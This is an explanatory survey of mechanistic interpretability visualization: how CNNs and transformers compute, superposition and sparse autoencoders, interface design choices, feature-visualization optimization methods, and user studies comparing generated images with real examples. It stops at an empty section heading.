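# Visualization interfaces for neural network internals

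## What there is to see inside a network, and what a display must choose

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern these steps, called weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer decided what any particular step is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these steps do by studying the intermediate results a trained network produces. Even a small network produces thousands of these results for a single input, too many to read usefully as a list of numbers. Visualization interfaces display a selection of them as, for example, a picture, a map, a page of text examples or a graph.

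Students use these displays to learn how networks work in general, while researchers use them to find out what a particular network has learned. Both need to know what the underlying data looks like, which is fairly easy to see in two teaching tools that run a real network in a web browser.

### An image in a convolutional network

Convolutional networks are a standard design for recognising images. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool, uses one trained to sort pictures into ten classes, including lifeboat, pizza, koala and espresso. A photograph of a cup of coffee enters this network as 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers.

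The first layer, or stage of computation, slides small grids of weights across the photograph. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into a new grid. If the weights suit a vertical edge, the sum is large wherever the photograph has one. Each number in the new grid is an activation, and the whole grid is a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Next, a simpler operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and another, called pooling, shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

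The network has four such convolutional layers. By the last pooling step, the image of the coffee cup has become ten maps of 13 by 13 numbers. The final layer puts these 1,690 numbers in a row and computes a weighted sum of them for each of the ten classes. A function called softmax then converts the ten sums into scores that add up to one. Espresso gets the highest score. Early layers in networks of this kind tend to respond to edges, and later ones to more complex things such as car headlights.

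*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the activations of one layer as a cube. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third runs through the channels, which are the detectors that the layer applies at every position. Olah and colleagues call a single cell of the cube a neuron, while Wang and colleagues use the word for a whole activation map. The word "unit" covers both, along with any other single component that a display can describe.

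### A sentence in a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lets users watch GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, process the words "Data visualization empowers". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It then turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes what the token is and where it stands in the sequence.

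These lists then pass through a stack of identical blocks. The smallest GPT-2, the subject of *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into attention scores, and copies a mixture of the values weighted by those scores. At "powers", a head with a high score for "em" would bring in the information that the word is "empowers". The MLP, which contains the transformer's neurons in the ordinary sense, then works on each token's list separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the list instead of overwriting it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this running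 total, the residual stream, as a shared memory. After the last block, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

Even for an input of only four tokens, each head produces ten attention scores (one for the first token, two for the second and so on), which makes 1,440 scores across 144 heads, not counting neuron activations. A language model's activations are also harder to display than those for the coffee cup. An activation map lines up with the photograph, so a reader can view it as a picture with little help. The list of numbers at "powers" has no such layout, and a reader learns almost nothing from a coloured strip of its values. Displays for language models have to use something else, usually text, to make the values meaningful.

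### Why a neuron rarely stands for one thing

Labeling each neuron with whatever activates it works only for some neurons, because others respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In a small language model examined in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

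Polysemantic neurons seem to be the norm in language models. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions for some 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the descriptions (under 2%) accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Some descriptions may have failed because GPT-4 described the neuron poorly, so the figure probably overstates the problem.

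The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons, instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in very small trained networks. When three equally important and equally rare features must be stored in two numbers, the best arrangement points their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Feature A gets the direction (1, 0), B gets (−0.5, 0.87) and C gets (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, term by term, adds the products and sets the result to zero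 if it is negative.

| Features present | Stored pair | Raw reading for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes back perfectly. Two active together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The method therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning most are absent most of the time, which is plausible for things like Korean text or floppy ears. Labelling neurons fails because the first stored number is −0.5 for both B and C, so that number alone is not enough to tell them apart.

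Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which occurs at a time, where each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, and so favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing here is in superposition.

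### Rewriting activations as features

If features are directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₙ**dₙ**

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction, and each f is the amount of that direction in the present input. An encoder computes the amounts with one layer of weights followed by ReLU. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the amounts. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so that each input ends up as a combination of a few features from a large set. Given the pair (−0.5, 0.87) from the triangle, a good sparse autoencoder would return "B, about 1" and nothing else.

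Bricken and colleagues applied the method to 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They obtained 4,096 features from 8 billion samples of activations, and between 512 and 131,072 features in other runs. The researcher picks that number, which is a reason for caution. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, note that one concept can split across several features as the set grows, and that the features may not match what the network uses. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether networks are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. A feature usually has a more coherent set of triggers than a neuron, so a display designer has a better chance of depicting it honestly.

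These displays followed the same shift in what people took the parts of a network to be. *Feature Visualization* traces the first method to Erhan and colleagues, who in 2009 introduced activation maximization, which adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds strongly. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, whose psychedelic pictures started a small art movement, according to a Google blog post by Olah and Satyanarayan (2018). The online journal Distill published much more legible images of single units in 2017 and whole interfaces built around them in 2018. As transformers took over, attention patterns became a popular subject. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues turned to features, as did independent work published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). By 2025 the public site Neuronpedia let anyone browse features of language models, and Circuit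 Tracer drew attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. The tools of 2026 include maps of tens of thousands of features and methods that use a second language model to describe activations in words.

### Four choices behind every display

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is still the clearest account of how such displays fit together. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues treat an interface as a combination of four interchangeable parts, each of which a designer must choose: content from the network, a style of presentation, a way of dividing the layer into pieces, and operations such as filtering.

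One choice is whether to describe a single unit, a feature, a whole layer or a computation that runs across layers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues use a photograph of a Labrador retriever as their running example. A display organised by channel can show that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer, but not where in the photograph it fired. A display organised by position shows where, but blends together everything the layer detected there. A display of individual neurons would show both, but it would contain tens of thousands of items. To describe a computation, the designer also needs attribution, an estimate of how much one part contributed to another. Olah and colleagues use a simple version, which multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it.

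A display must also choose how to depict what it shows. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposes a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each activation with a generated image of what the unit responds to, in place of a meaningless index number. It uses images rather than words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Links work well for showing computations, and colour for quantities. CNN Explainer, for example, draws activations from red to blue with white at zero, so the sign is visible at a glance.

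Position is trickier, because readers assume that nearby items are alike, and the display may not make clear in what way. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features of a small language model. GPT-5 mini described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and the map places features with similar descriptions close together, though they need not respond to the same inputs. The prompt to GPT-5 mini marked the relevant tokens with double angle brackets, and some descriptions treat those brackets as part of what the feature detects, so the prompt probably influenced at least some of the neighbourhoods.

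What to leave out is, I think most designers would agree, the hardest of the four.

The amount of information shown at once determines whether anyone can use the display. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call the aim "human scale" and acknowledge that every way of grouping activations loses information. They use matrix factorization to combine positions and channels that act together into a few groups, which apply only to a single image. The designer can tune the groups to preserve what the layer detected, what would change the answer, or what produced the present answer, and each choice gives a different picture of the same layer. Transformer Explainer instead shows one block and one head at a time, with a stack of cards to indicate the rest.

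The last choice is what the user may change. Hovering or zooming changes only the display. Changing the input reruns the network, as when a user uploads a photograph to CNN Explainer or types a sentence into Transformer Explainer. Transformer Explainer also has a temperature slider, which changes only the final probabilities and leaves the activations in the blocks unchanged. Some tools let users alter the internals themselves. Of the eleven interfaces that Huang and colleagues tabulate, seven allow this and four allow only inspection. The difference affects what a user can conclude. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) classes visualization among the techniques for generating hypotheses, and treats interventions on activations as the way to test causes.

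One of the 2018 interfaces combines these choices to compare two candidate labels for a photograph. It depicts channels from one GoogLeNet layer as generated images, showing only those with high attribution to the two labels. When the user hovers over a channel, a heatmap shows where in the photograph it fired. The display is easy to read, but it assumes that a channel means roughly the same thing from one image to the next and that the attribution method is reliable. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raise both assumptions themselves and call their interfaces speculative. They support the designs with examples and do not test whether people who use them understand GoogLeNet any better.

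### Three meanings of "helps understanding"

Such a test would first need a definition of "better." A display might be better because people like it, because they feel that they understand the network, or because it helps them predict what the network will do or act more effectively. Designers often report the first two, which a questionnaire can capture in minutes, but those results don't guarantee the third.

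Satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the right answers, another received explanations that added no information, and a third received none. People were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation. In the test that followed, the group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones and earned higher accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. The explanations concerned a benefits calculator, not a neural network, so the experiment is not evidence about any particular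 display.

The feeling of understanding is not a much more reliable measure. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding of a system lower after taking a test on it. For displays of network internals, the corresponding test is to have people use the display to predict how part of a network will respond to a new input.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, come close to separating all three meanings in a single study. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and some of them saw a circular chart, computed from the model's activations, showing traits the instructions were likely to produce, such as empathy and sycophancy. Participants were enthusiastic about the chart, and it raised their trust in the chatbot, but it did not change how they revised their instructions. They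 also misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, which suggests that participants could have learned something from the chart. However, the researchers compared those judgements with the activation scores themselves, so the result measures how far people's guesses were from the model's internals and only indirectly how far they were from the chatbot's behaviour.

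## Generating an image that shows what a unit responds to

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, and many displays of vision networks use these images as building blocks. It is easier to search a collection of photographs for ones that strongly activate the unit, but a photograph doesn't show which part of it caused the activation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit that fires for a photograph of a bird on a tree branch, and may be responding to either the bird or the branch. An image that starts as noise and changes only in ways that raise the activation ought to contain only what activates the unit. In practice, the image is usually illegible unless the designer builds in assumptions about what images should look like, and much of the research since 2009 has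 been about how to do this.

### Changing the image instead of the network

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Activation maximization, the method underneath feature visualization, freezes the weights and adjusts the image. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x, and R(x) for a penalty that grows as x looks less like an acceptable image. The goal is the image

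x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. No formula gives the answer for a real network, so a program starts from random noise and takes many small steps uphill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ( ∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

The derivative ∂a/∂x measures how fast the activation would rise if each pixel became brighter, and ε is the step size. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used almost no penalty.

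A toy unit illustrates the penalty's effect. Its input is a strip of four pixels, where positive values are bright and negative ones dark, and its activation is x₁ − 5x₂ + 5x₃ − x₄. Those weights are the sum of two patterns: (−2, −2, 2, 2), which detects an edge from dark to bright, and (3, −3, 3, −3), which detects stripes one pixel wide. Photographs have many edges and few such stripes, so the unit mostly detects edges in them. In this example, R is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the image starts as plain grey to keep the arithmetic short.

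| Step | Image, no penalty | Activation | Image, with penalty | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.1) | 5.2 | (0.1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.1) | 5.2 |
| 2 | (0.2, −1, 1, −0.2) | 10.4 | (0.08, −0.68, 0.68, −0.08) | 7.0 |
| 3 | (0.3, −1.5, 1.5, −0.3) | 15.6 | (0.03, −0.76, 0.76, −0.03) | 7.6 |
| Limit | none, it keeps growing | – | (−0.5, −1, 1, 0.5) | 9 |

The first step is the same in both runs because a grey strip has no differences to penalise. At the second step, the derivative of the activation is still (1, −5, 5, −1), but the derivative of the penalty is now (1.2, −3.2, 3.2, −1.2). The image in the penalised run moves by 0.1 times their difference, (−0.2, −1.8, 1.8, 0.2). Its outer pixels change sign at the fourth step and the strip settles into an edge, whereas without the penalty the pixels alternate between bright and dark along the strip and the contrast keeps increasing.

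### Choosing what to maximize

The same procedure works for any number the network computes, though the choice changes the picture. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, sets out the main options. Maximizing one neuron at one position shows what the network detects there. Maximizing a channel means maximizing the sum of its activations over all positions, so the pattern counts wherever it appears. Most of the article's images use this target.

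The DeepDream objective is the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The slope of a square is proportional to the value being squared, so maximizing the sum favors activations that are already large. DeepDream therefore exaggerates what it finds in a photograph, and its pictures are little help in understanding any one unit.

The target can also be a class, represented by either its raw score (the logit) or its probability after softmax. If the only two classes both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other class's score to −3 raises the target's probability to 0.993 without adding any evidence for the target to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from raw scores, though they say softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to use the probability, which is that an image that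 maximizes the score for "hartebeest" will probably activate "impala" as well, so it may not show what is particular to hartebeests.

The target can be a direction instead of a single neuron. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron in GoogLeNet produced a black-and-white mosaic. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look meaningful too, though less often than single neurons. Sparse autoencoders offer a less arbitrary choice of direction, and *SALVE* (2025) applies nearly the same procedure to their features.

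### Why the plain method produces noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), direct gradient ascent on a class probability with no penalty quickly reached over 99.99% confidence, but nobody could recognise the resulting images. They consist mostly of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next.

The toy unit has the same weakness. At equal contrast, its activation is 12 for the stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) and only 8 for the clean edge (−1, −1, 1, 1). This sensitivity to stripes hardly matters on photographs, but an optimizer that can produce any image will find it. Real networks have many such sensitivities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute part of the problem to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they don't think this fully explains it. The noise seems closely related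 to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

### Four remedies

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. The best known, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some programs instead blur the image slightly before each step, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) did in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Both approaches make neighbouring pixels more alike, which suppresses real edges and fine textures along with the noise. The right strength is also hard to set. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *Plug-In Inversion* that a low weight on total variation left noise and a high one left blur, and that the best weights for such penalties varied widely between networks.

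In the toy example, the same penalty can remove the very pattern a unit detects. For a unit that detects fine stripes, with weights (3, −3, 3, −3), the image settles at (1.5, 0, 0, −1.5), which fades from bright to dark and has no stripes.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit afterwards keep getting stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted images by up to 16 pixels, scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels. In the toy example, moving the stripes by one pixel changes their activation from 12 to −12, while moving the edge changes its activation from 8 to −2. Averaged over the original position and a shift each way, the stripes score −4 and the edge about 1.3, so the method favors the edge. Using these transformations assumes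 that a pattern's exact position, angle and size don't matter, which suits a dog detector better than a unit tuned to a precise angle.

A learned prior replaces these rules of thumb with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. The program adjusts the code's 4,096 numbers instead of the pixels, so it can produce only images that the generator can draw. The results look almost real, and Nguyen and colleagues report that they look much like the photographs that activate the unit most. It is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

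The last remedy changes how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and a Fourier transform computes the strength of each. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the strengths of different waves are not. The broad waves also carry most of the energy. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes the wave strengths, rescaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, and treats colours similarly. A step of a given size then changes broad shapes much more than fine detail.

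For the toy unit, an ordinary first step adds 0.2 of the edge pattern and 0.3 of the stripes. Doubling the scale for edges and halving the scale for stripes multiplies each amount by the square of its factor, because the scale affects both the slope and the distance moved. The step then adds 0.8 of the edge pattern and 0.075 of the stripes. The strip becomes (−0.725, −0.875, 0.875, 0.725), which is a clear edge after one step without any penalty.

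This rescaling changes which peak of the activation the search reaches first, but does not move the peaks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not say whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden penalty. They combined it with the random transformations and ran 2,560 steps for each image.

### A clear image contains the designer's preferences

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the role of the penalty exact. The image that maximizes a(x) − λR(x) also maximizes

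exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor behaves like a prior probability, a belief about which images are likely before looking at the network. In the toy example, R is 4 for the clean edge and 12 for the stripes, so choosing λ = 1 amounts to believing that the edge is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the stripes. The final image reflects both this belief and what the unit detects, and a viewer cannot separate the two from the image alone.

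Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, had made a similar objection in less mathematical terms, calling regularization a "pre-interpretation" that happens before any viewer interprets the image. One example is the preference for a single object in the middle. Early images for the class "bell pepper" showed pieces of pepper scattered over the canvas. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) corrected this by restricting some of the optimization to the centre, which often gave a single, complete object. But the scattered pieces may have been informative about a question Nguyen and colleagues raise, which is whether the network ever learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. Favouring one centred object makes that question harder to answer from the image.

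Researchers' preferences also affect the images when they tune the settings. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted the technique to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and kept whichever setting looked better at each stage. For one feature, stronger penalties and transformations turned a muddy texture into a clean, cable-like structure. Real images that activate the feature also show cables, so the change was probably an improvement. Without such a check, choosing by eye will tend to favour images that look like objects people can name.

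A designer doesn't have to aim for realism, though. *Plug-In Inversion* randomly changes the image's colours during optimization. The results are garish, but they contain more recognisable content and no longer need a total variation penalty. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues conjecture that when an optimizer can't score well through natural colours, it has to produce meaningful content instead.

### Several images for one unit

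Even a faithful image may show only one of the things that activate a unit, and restarting from different noise often leads to much the same picture. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimizing several images together and penalising them for being alike. The program first computes a Gram matrix for each image, a table of how strongly each pair of channels fires in the same places:

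Gᵢⱼ = Σ (channel i at a position) × (channel j at that position), summed over all positions

It then flattens each table into a list of numbers, computes the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of images, and subtracts the total from the objective.

Suppose there are two channels and two positions. In image A, both channels fire at the first position, and every entry in the table is 1. In image B, both fire at the second position, which gives the same table and a similarity to A of 1. In image C, the channels fire at different positions, so the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the similarity to A is 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of patterns, but not moving the same combination to a new position.

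A single optimized image can give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet channel, a single image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. In a diverse set of optimized images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested fur texture instead. Photographs mostly supported the fur reading, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. For another channel, the diverse images showed several kinds of ball.

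Pushing the images to differ can also add things the unit doesn't respond to, and stray eyes are a common example. Other methods start the search from averages of different groups of photographs, or activate a second unit at the same time, so that "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" give two different birds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that all these methods leave open how different the images should be and how to measure the difference.

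### Why vision transformers proved harder

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but much less well on later networks. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process them as tokens, as a language model does with words. Some older regularizers could not run on vision transformers. For example, the popular DeepInversion method compares the generated image with statistics that many convolutional networks store in their batch normalization layers, and vision transformers have no such layers.

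The Fourier method ran, but its images were full of noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated ten images for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem, and adding more random transformations did not help.

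The choice of unit also matters. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got only noise from the attention heads' keys, queries and values, but got clear images from the MLP's hidden layer by adding up a unit's activation over all patches. One unit's image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit activated strongly on the gravel but not on the lizard. The MLP layer has 3,072 numbers per patch and the others have 768, so the researchers suspect that the smaller layers pack several concepts into each number. This fits the superposition account, but they did not test it directly.

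These difficulties make it risky to infer a network's properties from the style of its images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found that images from a vision transformer were more abstract and diffuse than those from three convolutional networks. They attributed this to attention, which mixes information across the whole picture. But they used a Fourier method on all four networks, and given what Fel and colleagues found, the diffuseness could come partly from that method.

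### MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, replaces the frequency penalty with a fixed rule. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, which start at random values. At each of 256 steps, it builds the image, adds a little noise, takes a random crop that covers about a quarter of the picture on average, measures the activation, and uses the gradient to update the phases. A transparency mask then hides the areas where the gradients stayed small.

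Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, there is no λ to tune and excess high frequencies cannot build up. This choice is based on experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. Six other classifiers recognised 64% to 96% of the class images that MACO made from one vision transformer, compared with 25% to 61% for the 2017 method.

Making the images more natural lowers the activations. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less natural. They also warn that an image may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network relies on by accident. MACO is still used, for instance in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), to visualize the units behind a classification.

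*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects reference photographs, either random members of a class or the image patches that most activate an inner unit, and records how their activations in a few layers are distributed. Instead of maximizing the activation, it adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are (6, 5, 4, 2) in the generated image and (0, 3, 0, 1) in a reference. Sorting the reference values in descending order gives the targets for the generated image, (3, 1, 0, 0). The mean squared error is (9 + 16 + 16 + 4) / 4, or 11.25, and gradient descent reduces it. The strongest position stays the strongest, but the channel can no longer fire everywhere at once. In older images, channels firing everywhere produce repeated eyes and beaks.

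Matching real photographs can add features that the unit doesn't respond to. For example, the image generated for a unit that detects birds' beaks would also show grass if the birds in the reference photographs stand on it. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its attribution to the unit before comparing the generated image with the photographs. The method still penalizes total variation and extreme pixel values. Generating an image takes two to three minutes for an inner unit and about 40 seconds for a class.

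VITAL's images are much more legible than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, named the right class for 68% of VITAL's images from a large vision transformer, compared with 4% of MACO's and 65% of real photographs. However, VITAL builds each class image from photographs of that class, which almost guarantees a recognisable result. The score therefore shows that the images are easy to read, but gives little evidence of whether they add anything to the photographs. Both VITAL and MACO also did well in tests with people.

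### Learned priors return

Better image generators have since revived the learned prior. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw an image that activates the chosen neuron. This limits the result to what a prompt can express, and Zhou and colleagues argue that many features have no good description in words. Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It starts from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a photograph in small steps, and at each step nudges the picture towards a higher activation. The outcome is a sample from

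q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, s is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the nudge. Sampling gives a range of typical images instead of the single highest peak, which in a space with so many dimensions may be quite unlike anything the network normally receives. On 100 sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, automatic measures rated these images as more natural than MACO's at similar activations. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior has a bias of its own, towards natural-looking pictures, and could miss evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural.

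Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied Stable Diffusion itself. They optimized the compressed representation the model works on, and got only noise unless they started from an image the model had already generated with the target feature turned up. Single channels gave mixtures such as fur, eyes and paws, while sparse-autoencoder features gave clearer pictures. One feature produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images that activated it shared a composition along that diagonal but no object or texture, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from those images alone. However, the generated image activated the feature at 10.6, compared with a peak of 3 to 4 in normal operation, so a separate check is needed to tell whether such a picture reflects the feature's ordinary behaviour.

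## Choosing between generated images and real examples

In the first test of this question, in 2020, people predicted a unit's behavior better after studying the photographs that activate it most than after studying generated images. If generated images isolate what a unit responds to, they should have helped people more than the photographs did.

### One trial of the prediction task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1) and images from the 2017 method. Each trial concerns one channel, whose activation is averaged over all positions in the image. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on one side and nine that activate it as weakly as possible on the other. Two new photographs, the queries, appear between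 them, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the query they think activates the channel strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. There is no time limit, and a green frame marks the right answer after the participant responds.

In one trial, the right answer was a photograph of a frog. The strong references, which were generated images, contained eyes and earthy colours, while the weak ones contained eyes and shapes like limbs. A frog has all of these, so the participant had to judge which resemblance mattered. For this channel, eight of ten people answered correctly with generated references and nine of ten with photographs.

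The queries are always photographs, and only the references change between conditions. In the real-example condition, both sets of references come from the same collection of 50,000 photographs as the queries. In the generated condition, an optimizer makes the strong set by raising the channel's activation and the weak set by lowering it. A control condition has no references.

### Photographs led to better predictions

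The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels across nine layers. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated references and 92% of the time with real ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The generated images therefore helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

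A ten-point gap is larger than it looks, because guessing already gives 50%. Suppose that a participant knows the answer on a share k of the trials and tosses a coin on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

As a rough model, suppose participants either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right. An accuracy of 82% then means they guess on 36% of trials, while the 92% they reach with photographs means they guess on 16%. When participants were right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

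The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many references appeared and whether they included weak ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the original comparison with 260 online crowdworkers.

| Experiment | Participants | References on screen | Accuracy, generated images | Accuracy, real examples |
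|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 10 | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | one strong | 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, repeat | 260 | nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

Going from one strong reference to the full set of eighteen raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs and by about 7 with generated images. One possible explanation is that nine photographs vary in background, lighting and viewpoint, which makes their common features easier to notice, while nine generated images of one channel also share the optimizer's style. The experiment did not test this explanation.

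The 82% for generated images is the highest of the three estimates for the full display, and it comes from the smallest group. The later figures of 72% and 65% are probably a better guide to what a designer can expect. Some of the variation may be because the experiments used different selections of channels.

In the second experiment, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the ten people who knew convolutional networks and the thirteen who did not. The groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, but both did better with photographs than with generated images. Experts who had used feature visualization were not consistently better at reading the generated images than the other experts.

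Critics had also suspected that published images make the method look better than it is, since researchers choose which units to show. The first experiment therefore included nine channels picked for their legible images. Accuracy was slightly higher on these than on randomly chosen channels. The difference was significant when the analysis pooled both kinds of reference (p = 0.035), but not for either kind alone. Photographs also led to higher accuracy than generated images on the hand-picked channels, so the result can't be explained by a random selection that happened to include channels with poor generated images.

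Participants' opinions of the generated images varied far more than their performance with them. They rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how intuitive the images were as an explanation of the photographs that most strongly activated a channel. The average was near zero, and individual ratings spread widely on both sides. Some participants described the images as exhausting to understand. All three channels in this part had been selected as interpretable in the 2017 article.

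### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

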